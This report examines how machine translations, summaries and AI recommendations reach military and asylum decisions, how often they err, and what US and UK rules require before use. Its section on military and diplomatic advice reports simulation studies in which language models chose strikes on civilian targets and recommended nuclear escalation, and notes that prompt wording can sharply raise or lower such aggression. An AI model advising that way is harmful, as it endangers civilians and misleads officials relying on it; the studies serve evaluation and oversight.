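# Rules for relying on automated language outputs in military and government decisions

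## What are automated language outputs, and how do they reach a decision?

Officials usually rely on text prepared from original sources, such as a translation or a briefing note. A commander who approves a strike has usually not heard the intercepted call behind it, and a civil servant who refuses a benefit may know the claimant only from a file. Linguists, clerks and analysts used to prepare this text, but since about 2023, software built on large language models (programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce plausible new text) has done a growing share of the work.

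A *language output* is text that software produces and officials use in their work. The *source record* is the original material behind it, such as an interview, an intercepted message, a case file, or a database entry. An output can depart from its source record by *fabrication* (often called hallucination), which adds content that nothing in the record supports, or by *omission*, which leaves out something important. A reader who has only the output may catch a fabrication, because invented details sometimes look odd, but nothing in the output shows that something was left out.

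### Kinds of output and their official uses

Translation is the most familiar kind of automated language output. During a Pacific deployment in 2024, Captain Kristin Enzenauer of the US Marines used language models to translate and summarise foreign news, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. Transcription turns speech into text. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), a survey of prospective uses, points out that intelligence analysts need transcription for recorded audio, which has to become text before a language model can translate or analyse it.

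A summary condenses a longer record. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool that summarizes asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. In the United States, the inspector general for veterans' affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaire responses and other material from inspections of healthcare facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*).

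When a user queries a document search tool, the software selects passages that seem to match the question, and a model then writes a reply from them. If the search misses the relevant document, the reply can accurately reflect everything the model received and still be wrong. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began moving its policy search, which covers more than 50,000 defence documents, into GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform (CDAO, 2026).

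Drafts are texts that an official will send under an office's name. Pentagon officials spoke openly in June 2026 about using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's (2026) *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

Some software sorts cases into categories and adds a written reason for each classification. For example, a benefits office's system might flag a claim for a fraud check and add the line "declared rent exceeds declared income". That line may not be the cause of the flag, though the officer will naturally read it that way. A language model can write a plausible reason after the fact, regardless of which features determined the classification.

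The last kind of output is a recommended course of action. The Pentagon's Agent Network project applies AI to campaign planning, battle management and decision support, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). *Artificial Eyes*, by the security firm Recorded Future, found that China's armed forces and defence industry have built tools that reportedly write intelligence products, answer questions and make recommendations. A *decision-support system* is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used for strikes in Iran in 2026.

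Some automated language outputs are easier to check than others. A translation, transcript or summary has a definite source record, and a person with time and the right language can compare the two. A recommendation draws on many records and adds a judgement, so a person checking it has to ask whether each fact is supported and whether the conclusion follows.

### From a foreign message to a commander's decision

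In a hypothetical case, a listening post intercepts a text message. Software translates it, a second tool summarises the day's 300 translations, an officer turns the summary into a briefing, and a commander acts on the briefing.

| Stage | Text at this stage | What its reader can check it against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message, in exact English | "My cousin says they might bring the trucks to the old dairy on Thursday, if the bridge is still shut." | – |
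| Translation | "They will bring the trucks to the old dairy on Thursday if the bridge is closed." | The original, in a language the analyst cannot read |
| Summary | "Trucks to move to old dairy Thursday." | The translation, if the summary gives a message number |
| Briefing | "Enemy vehicles expected at dairy site Thursday." | The summary |
| Decision | The commander approves a strike on the dairy for Thursday. | The briefing |

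The translation omits the cousin and the "might", so it presents hearsay as a definite plan. The summary omits the bridge. The briefing adds the word "enemy", which is a fabrication because the message contains nothing about whose trucks these are. Translating and summarising are *upstream tasks*, early steps whose results are used in later ones. The strike approval is the *downstream decision*.

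The source record becomes hard to check as soon as it is translated. The analyst can still open the original but cannot read it, so checking the translation requires a linguist. Once the messages are summarised, readers lose the source entirely unless each statement carries a reference, because nobody will search 300 messages for the one about trucks. Even a careful check can then fail. A briefing officer who compares the briefing with the summary may strike out "enemy", but will miss the omission of "might" and the bridge because the summary omits them too. If one model translates and summarises in a single step, there is no separate translation to inspect.

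Human staff make the same mistakes. A tired linguist can drop a "might" as easily as a machine can, but a commander's staff can call her and ask how sure she was. Asking the software again may just produce different text. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason.

Parts of this chain already exist. Officers of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, in which Enzenauer served, described two of them in DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*. The unit used a generative model to summarise incoming situation reports. A separate commercial tool found and summarised mentions of the unit in foreign media. Officers presented the result to commanders "probably biweekly", according to Enzenauer. A press digest is very different from a strike order, but the foreign text reaches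 the commander in much the same way.

### From an interview to an asylum decision

In a UK asylum case, the claimant's interview is transcribed, and the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript. The caseworker uses a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, to get answers about conditions in the claimant's country, and then writes the decision.

Here the source record stays in the file, but the design of the tool affects whether the caseworker goes back to it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the designers of the policy search meant users to open the full policy document before relying on an answer. The designers of the summary tool left out references to the transcript during the pilot, to keep the technology simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they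 were careful enough to search the transcript for the passages behind the summary.

Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding an asylum claim (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) criticises the tools on the grounds that caseworkers have no obligation to verify outputs against the original material. Both statements can be true, because a duty to read the file is weaker than a *verification duty*, a rule that a named person must check an output against something else before anyone uses it. A caseworker could read the summary first and then the transcript, with the summary's version of events already in mind, and never compare the two.

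Claimants are best placed to notice a mistake in the summary of their case, but they do not see it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that they do not learn that software summarised their case. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its conclusions need some caution, but it drew these findings from ministers' letters and official replies to information requests.

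The two sides also disagree about what the tool is. The Home Office calls it an aid that replaces no part of the decision. Open Rights Group replies that both tools write new text and can filter, reframe or omit facts relevant to the decision. This matters because many rules reserve their strictest demands for a *high-impact use*, meaning one whose output is a main basis for a decision with serious effects on rights, safety or access to services. Nobody doubts that refusing asylum has serious effects, so the dispute is over whether the tools' output is a main basis for the decision.

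### Testing, verifying and auditing

"Checking" a system can mean three different things. Testing happens before use and measures whether the system performs well enough on trial cases. Verifying means checking whether a single output is right before somebody acts on it. In an *output audit*, someone other than the user checks a sample of outputs from real use to estimate how often and how badly they are wrong.

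In the 2024 pilot of asylum summaries, specialists checked every summary for accuracy and withdrew the faulty ones before any caseworker used them. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. Because the pilot tested the tool together with the specialists' filtering, we can't conclude from it how caseworkers would do with unfiltered summaries.

After the national rollout in April 2026, experts sampled 203 summaries up to July, a period in which the Home Office processed an estimated 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The sample covers only about 0.3% of cases, but if the experts drew it at random, their estimate of the overall error rate should fall within about seven percentage points of the truth. The total number of cases hardly affects that margin. A random sample of this size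 is less reliable for finding rare errors. A serious fault that affects one summary in 200 would affect some 350 of 70,000 cases, yet the sample would miss it entirely more than a third of the time. Only verification, not an audit of this kind, protects the claimants whose summaries fell outside the sample.

How well verification works depends on the *detection rate*, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices. In a hypothetical case where 10 of 100 outputs are faulty and the reviewer notices 6 of them, the other 4 still go through with a human signature.

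A well-known reason for low detection rates is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The Home Office interviewed pilot users to look for over-reliance, and none who had used the summary tool felt it had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because someone who relied too much on the summaries would probably have given the same answer.

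Auditors also need stored outputs to sample. In August 2026 the US National Archives advised agencies that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside record-keeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If an official acts on an AI summary and keeps no copy, nobody can later check what the summary left out.

### How many officials use these tools

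GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to US service members, defence civilians and contractors. It offers commercial chatbots that can also answer questions from documents the user uploads. In September 2026, a top Pentagon official said it had drawn more than 2 million users in one week, the highest figure so far (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). In the same week, another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used it (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same date and count users the same way, but Mazol's may have been older.

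Either way, more than half the workforce has tried the platform, but regular use is lower. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, described the June total as daily users. That total almost certainly counted everyone who had logged in at least once, because Mazol put near-daily users at about half a million three months later. Prompt counts also suggest lower regular use. By May the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, 2026), which is around 44 prompts per person in five months, or roughly two a week.

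None of these figures measures how many outputs inform important decisions. Much of the use is back-office work, but that may change as the models move closer to operations. Mazol said the department would extend them to its secret and top-secret networks, and Fudan University notes that eight companies had agreed by May 2026 to supply AI for classified systems.

Civil government has no equivalent count. The nearest single platform is the US State Department's StateChat, and the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page promoting a sponsored webcast. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year before. Only 1,818 of them had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global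 Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The list also includes predictive models and other software that writes no text. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

These inventories are rough. Agencies fill them in themselves, and some offices are unsure what to report, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Brookings puts the growth from 2024 to 2025 at 69%, while the official totals give 105%. The inventories also list uses without showing their scale, so Britain's asylum summary tool would take up one line in such a list.

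## How often are these outputs wrong, and in what ways?

Current models translate major languages about as well as ordinary professional translators, and sometimes better. They do much worse on some dialects and small languages, and usually worse on recorded speech. Error rates therefore depend heavily on the material, and a rate measured on one kind of output is a poor guide to another. Some of the models' most serious errors occur in sentences that read fluently.

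### Kinds of error

Fabrication and omission are the broadest kinds of error, but a checker has to look for others too. The table illustrates six of them with the intercepted message about the trucks: "My cousin says they might bring the trucks to the old dairy on Thursday, if the bridge is still shut."

| Error | Faulty output | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | "They might bring the trucks and two guns to the old dairy." | Nobody mentioned guns |
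| Omission | "They might bring the trucks to the old dairy on Thursday." | The cousin and the bridge are missing |
| Substitution | "They might bring the trucks to the old quarry." | Wrong place |
| Reversal | "They might bring the trucks if the bridge is open." | Opposite condition |
| Overgeneralisation | "They bring trucks to the old dairy on Thursdays." | One possible trip has become a habit |
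| False citation | A correct statement that refers to a different message | The reference does not support it |

Evaluators also often grade each error as minor or major. They usually don't know what the text will be used for, so their grades are a limited guide to how serious an error would be in official work. Writing "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday" would be a minor error in a press digest, but in text used to plan a strike, it could lead to an attack on the wrong people.

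### Translation

The best-known public test is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, tested partly on texts chosen for their difficulty. For 14 language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it out of 100.

| From English into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
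| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 |

Different people marked each language, so scores can be compared only within a row. A score of 80 also doesn't mean that 80% of the text was right. The counts of marked errors are easier to interpret. Across all the translations, a passage of about 100 words had an average of 0.2 major errors in Japanese and 1.7 in Icelandic.

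Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translators in 10 of the 16 language pairs evaluated by people. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them, compared with 7 of 11 a year earlier, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). The translators were professionals, but their work did not necessarily get the extra editing that a sworn translation would. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviewed the human translations from the 2022 to 2024 contests and found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of passages, depending on the language pair.

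People may produce better translations by correcting a machine's draft than by translating from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automated judge ranked corrected drafts first on average and translations from scratch in the middle. However, the judge was a language model, and it may simply favour text that stays close to the wording of the source.

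A model's accuracy in one language is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. Claude 4 scored 90 in Serbian and 48 in Icelandic. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the dialect. Automatic scoring ranked the contest entry Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Egyptian Arabic, but the human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, systems often answered in Swahili, and the best score was 9.8. The human translator scored only 9.6, though, and the four annotators barely agreed, so the Maasai scores can't measure how far the systems fall short of a competent person.

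None of these 16 pairs tests translation into English, which is what an American intelligence analyst or a British asylum caseworker mostly needs. Failures probably look different in that direction. Any Icelander will notice when a model writes poor Icelandic, but when a model misinterprets an Egyptian speaker, its English will still be good, so the analyst will have no warning of the error.

The models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. By 2026 the standard tests had become too easy to separate the best systems, so *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 items that current models get wrong. Nearly three-quarters of them are translations into English. Contributors could add an item only if at least eight of ten models failed it and a human translation passed. Each item has its own rules for a correct answer. One asks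 for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" and requires that the word for "nurse" not imply a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

On a set of 911 text items, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate about 2%. Human translations passed about 99%, though the selection nearly guaranteed that. The contributors went looking for failures, so these figures don't represent everyday error rates. When Zouhar and colleagues gave the models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, which shows that the failures came mostly from missing the trap rather than from a lack of language skill. Asking the models to work out their own rules first raised the rate only to 13%. An analyst who knows that the speaker is a woman, or that "the dairy" is a nickname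 for a checkpoint, can therefore prevent some errors by saying so in the request.

Figures on ordinary errors in 2026 come from that year's WMT contest. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, including weak ones. Annotators graded 49.1% of these errors as major but didn't record error types, so the data can't show how many were wrong names, reversed negations or omissions.

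Names and negation matter a great deal in intelligence work, but the usual scoring software can miss errors in them. This software typically compares a translation with a human reference translation. Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged the references for 705 passages in each of three languages and checked whether the scores fell as they should. When they swapped one name for another, two older scoring methods gave the damaged reference the higher score at least 95% of the time, and the two best newer methods did so in about a quarter of passages. With reversed negations, the methods made this mistake in no more than 7% of cases. The experiment tested scoring, not translation, so it doesn't show how often models get names wrong, but it does mean that a vendor's high automatic score is no evidence that the names are right. Human translators get names wrong too. Such errors made up 3% to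 15% of the errors in human translations in the three language pairs where annotators counted them separately.

### Transcription

If software transcribes a surname wrongly, the mistake will reach the briefing even if the translation is perfect. The 2025 contest gives an indirect measure of the damage from transcription errors. Kocmi and colleagues took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and transcribed them with Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model from 2023. The competing systems could work from the transcript or the recording. Speech got the lowest scores overall, which the organisers think is probably due to transcription errors. For Estonian, the best system scored 71 on speech and 83 on news; the scores were 72 and 86 for Italian, and 77 and 84 for Russian. However, speech and news came out almost level in Icelandic, and news was harder in Egyptian Arabic.

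These scores mix mishearing with mistranslation, so they can't be converted into a rate of wrong words. Whisper sometimes hallucinated, and the organisers used an older version for those clips. Newer recognition software may well do better than a 2023 model, but an intercepted radio call or an asylum interview through an interpreter is probably harder to transcribe than a YouTube video.

### Summaries and answers with citations

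Measuring errors in a summary requires counting both fabrications and omissions. To find fabrications, a checker looks in the source record for support for each statement in the summary. To find omissions, the checker lists the facts in the record that matter and sees which of them the summary contains. Counting omissions is slower and requires judgement about which facts matter, so checkers may be tempted to count only fabrications. If a claimant describes ten events, one of which is torture by the police, and the summary accurately reports only the other nine, a checker looking for fabrications would find no errors.

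Checkers can miss overgeneralisation for a similar reason. If two villagers are recorded as saying that soldiers came at night, and the summary reads "villagers reported night raids", a checker will find support for the statement and may pass it. But the wording suggests many witnesses and several raids, when the record has only two witnesses and possibly one visit.

There is little military evidence on these errors. Johansson and Riihonen had Copilot summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well and kept the essential points when asked for other lengths and formats. However, they did not count errors, and the model behind Copilot at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, is several generations old. A favourable impression from a few documents is weak evidence, especially as specialists in the Home Office pilot had to withdraw some summaries of real asylum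 interviews.

An answer with citations can still be wrong, though it looks safer because the reader can follow the reference. The cited document may not exist, may not support the statement, or may be out of date, as when a policy search cites last year's guidance on a country whose government has since fallen. Software can easily confirm that a document exists, but someone has to read the passage to check that it supports the statement, and has to know whether a newer document has replaced it.

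### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose an office translates 1,000 messages. Of these, 900 are in a standard language, where 2% of translations have a serious error, and 100 are in a dialect, where 30% do. That makes 48 bad translations, so the office can truthfully report about 95% accuracy, but the analyst who handles the dialect gets a bad translation almost one time in three. These numbers are invented, but the WMT results show similar unevenness between languages, and between speech and news. The unevenness matters most when the hard cases are also the important ones. For example, intercepted conversations may well contain more slang, nicknames and phone-line noise than news text does.

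Average scores also tend to measure how much of a text is wrong, but how much an error changes the meaning is what matters. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, scrambling letters throughout a reference lowered the score from xCOMET, one of the better scoring methods, by 0.33 on average, while reversing the main negation lowered it by only 0.07. Any reader could see through the typos in the scrambled text, but the reversed text stated the opposite of the truth in clean prose. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) likewise warns that advanced systems still make errors that badly distort the meaning, and that standard quality scores fail to capture them.

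Fluency also makes errors harder for people to notice. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual people to rate a sample of the translations in their collection. The raters gave human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations 77. After reading the rules for each item, they scored the translations again and gave the human ones 91 and Gemini's 68. General-purpose AI judges that weren't given the rules mostly rated Gemini's translations above the human ones.

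Even human scores for translation quality are less reliable than they look. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human annotators drops sharply when they have to mark and classify individual errors, and also for languages with little training data. A small difference between two systems' scores is therefore weak evidence that one translates better than the other.

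### Models that give military and diplomatic advice

Advice in a crisis is harder to check than a translation because there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers have therefore put models into simulated crises and recorded the models' choices.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Deliberately striking a civilian target breaks the law of war's principle of distinction, which requires attacks to be aimed only at military objectives.

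Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in 17%. They averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an assumed number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five.

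These results are bad, but the percentages make them look worse than they are. A simulation allows up to 252 choices, and picking at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so the models avoided such targets most of the time. Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. Newer models have also replaced all three, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for current systems. The difference between Llama and Gemini may be the most useful result for a buyer, because both models were tested under identical conditions.

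In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter asked whether ordinary users can restrain a model. They reused a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested had tended to escalate. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter changed either the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or a few lines of the instructions.

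The model's average escalation score was 6.37 when its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was 1. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Telling the model to think through ways to de-escalate before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated simulated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

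That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment used ten runs per setting and a single model that was small even in 2025. The score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a government that conceded everything on the first day would score very well. And if one sentence can more than halve a model's aggression, a differently worded sentence can presumably raise it. The result is a good reason to control how staff phrase their requests, but it doesn't show that the advice is sound.

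Two studies of newer models seem to contradict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

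Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. Even if each decision independently carried only a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models faced an opponent who retaliated, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. To imitate accidents, the simulation also occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, which happened at least once in 86% of games.

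Deadlines had a particularly strong effect. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models, so anyone who tested it only under those conditions would have judged it cautious. When it faced a deadline, it escalated as far as a final nuclear warning and won 75% of its games.

None of these simulations reproduces staff work. A planning officer gives a model documents, asks for a draft, challenges it, and shows the result to colleagues and perhaps a lawyer. In the simulations, the model plays the head of state and picks from a menu of options. The menu distorts the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Military versions of these models, with their own instructions and documents, may also behave differently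 from the public ones.

Comparisons with people are rare. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but their own study includes no human answers. *WARBENCH* (2026) addresses the lack of correct answers with checklists written by three experts in military law, which a language model uses to grade each proposed course of action. The checklists make it possible to judge a plan unlawful, but the grade may be wrong if the model misapplies them.

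Inconsistency is the finding most likely to carry over to real offices. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. In escalation scenarios, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees only one of those answers. The models ran at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably have made their answers steadier, but not necessarily more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

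## What do military and intelligence rules require before an output is used?

Few published military rules require anyone to compare an automated translation or summary with its source record. The best-known American rule covers weapons, so it does not cover most software that only writes text or gives advice. Other rules apply to text, but the broadest does not specify what the text should be checked against, and the more specific ones cover only press material or finished intelligence reports. The law of war applies to any output that staff use to plan an attack, but it requires only feasible checks.

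### Directive 3000.09 and the software it misses

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected.

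The directive's main check applies to types of weapon rather than individual decisions. Senior officials must review most kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before units receive them. They assess whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and whether operators can understand and control it. The records from these reviews are test results and approvals. Anyone who operates such a weapon or orders its use must also use appropriate care and obey the law of war, but the directive does not require them to check any specific text before a strike.

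The key phrase has never been clearly defined, as the Arms Control Association points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is vague because a ship's gun that must shoot down a missile within seconds leaves much less room for judgement than a strike planned over a week, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But such a flexible phrase is nearly useless to an auditor trying to decide whether an officer who spent 20 seconds on a recommended target complied.

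A larger problem is the directive's scope. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They think such systems have escaped scrutiny because a person still makes the decision, but the software has already narrowed that person's options. Commanders under time pressure also find its recommendations hard to verify independently.

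The memo describes a hypothetical case in which software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already nearby, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. If that munition is an ordinary guided bomb, no part of the process needs a review under the directive's rules for autonomous weapons, even though software proposed the target and the weapon and estimated the civilian harm.

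Rosen and Anderson-Samways are largely right, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. The directive therefore covers target-finding software built into a weapon but not the same software on a planner's laptop. This is a poor distinction because a wrong suggestion can kill the same people in either case.

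Extending the directive also has drawbacks. Its review process suits weapons, which change slowly, but suppliers may replace a language model several times a year. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for updating the existing definitions and acknowledges that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The 2023 directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

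### "Distrust and verify all outputs"

The Marine Corps has a much broader rule about text. Its December 2024 guidance on generative AI, NAVMC 5239.1, warns that models can hallucinate and adds that "System users should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’*.

The quoted sentence does not specify what the user should check the output against. A Marine who asks for a summary of the day's situation reports can check it by rereading the reports, but one who asks for a translation of a Tagalog news article cannot check it against the article without knowing Tagalog. That Marine may judge only whether the English sounds plausible.

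Verifying everything would also use up much of the time the tools save. To verify a summary of 40 reports properly, someone has to read the 40 reports. Marines will presumably check some outputs carefully and others hardly at all, and the sentence gives no guidance on which to check carefully. It also uses "should", which is weaker than "must", although Breaking Defense describes it as a mandate.

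The record-keeping duties cover tools rather than outputs. Commands must know who develops, owns and uses their AI systems, keep track of the tools, and apply a recognised method of risk assessment. They must also set up task forces to list preferred tools for common jobs. None of the duties that Breaking Defense describes requires Marines to record that they checked an output or what they found. The guidance also discourages commands from banning generative AI, which is sensible if the alternative is Marines secretly using it on their own phones.

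### Stricter rules for press releases

Public affairs offices have more detailed instructions. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Instruction 5400.19, 2025) covers material such as news releases, articles and social media posts. Before an office uses generative AI to produce information for the public, it must have a plan that identifies who will review the outputs and verify that they are fit for release.

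The instruction also suggests that reviewers check that each statement is attributed to the right person or organisation, that it reflects sources generally considered authoritative, and that no newer source has proved it wrong or outdated. These are good tests for the false citations and outdated answers that policy search tools can produce. However, a plan only "may include" these criteria, so an office could comply with a much less thorough check.

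A decision matrix then determines whether the public must be told about the AI use. For products about national security, sensitive operations or public safety, it requires a notice if AI created content central to the product and recommends one if AI only edited the text, for example to improve readability. Separately, staff must disclose any use of generative AI in official writing that carries their byline. A second matrix covers the use of generative AI in public affairs work more generally.

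The Department of Defense requires a lasting record of AI use in the file's metadata. The record must state the purpose or extent of the use and that staff reviewed and verified the product. If someone asks, the office must be able to identify which parts the software created. Staff must also report unexpected or oddly repetitive outputs, along with the prompts that produced them, because such outputs can indicate tampering. The metadata need not show what the reviewer compared or corrected, so it would be of limited use to anyone investigating a mistake.

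Staff must identify the sources and characteristics of the data behind a model, including its size, completeness and bias. This requirement looks unrealistic, because the makers of leading commercial models publish little of that information and a press officer cannot find it out alone.

The instruction explicitly excludes AI use outside public affairs. Staff who use AI to write a press release about a strike must follow detailed rules on review, disclosure and metadata, but no equivalent instruction covers the AI summary that helped a commander choose the target. The instruction probably also excludes the reports to Congress that officials draft with GenAI.mil, since these do not normally go out through public affairs channels.

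### Sourcing standards for intelligence reports

Two older directives apply to US intelligence reports regardless of what software helped produce them, though neither was written for AI. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain uncertainty, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means a chance of roughly 55% to 80%. Directive 206 requires distributed analytic reports to cite their sources in notes, with enough detail for readers to trace them and judge how far to trust them.

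Both apply when an agency distributes an analytic report. The report's analysts and their reviewers check it, the citations form the record, and agencies evaluate samples of finished reports against the standards. This is closer to a true duty to verify than anything in Directive 3000.09, because somebody has to find the source for each sentence that needs a citation.

These standards would have improved the briefing in the hypothetical example of the trucks at the dairy. An analyst would have had to give a reference for "Enemy vehicles expected at dairy site Thursday" and, when looking for one, would have found that nothing identified the trucks as the enemy's. The analyst would also have had to justify the word "expected," for which the only basis was one intercepted message.

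But the reference would most likely have led only to the translation, which already presented hearsay as a plan. If analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, they arguably must also disclose that a machine translated the message and how reliable the machine is in that dialect. An explicit rule would be safer, because the analyst may not know who or what did the translation.

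The two directives also leave out much of what commanders read. A raw translation is not an analytic report, and a chatbot's answer to an officer usually is not one either. A battalion's staff may write a briefing without involving an intelligence agency, although military training on intelligence writing draws on the same standards.

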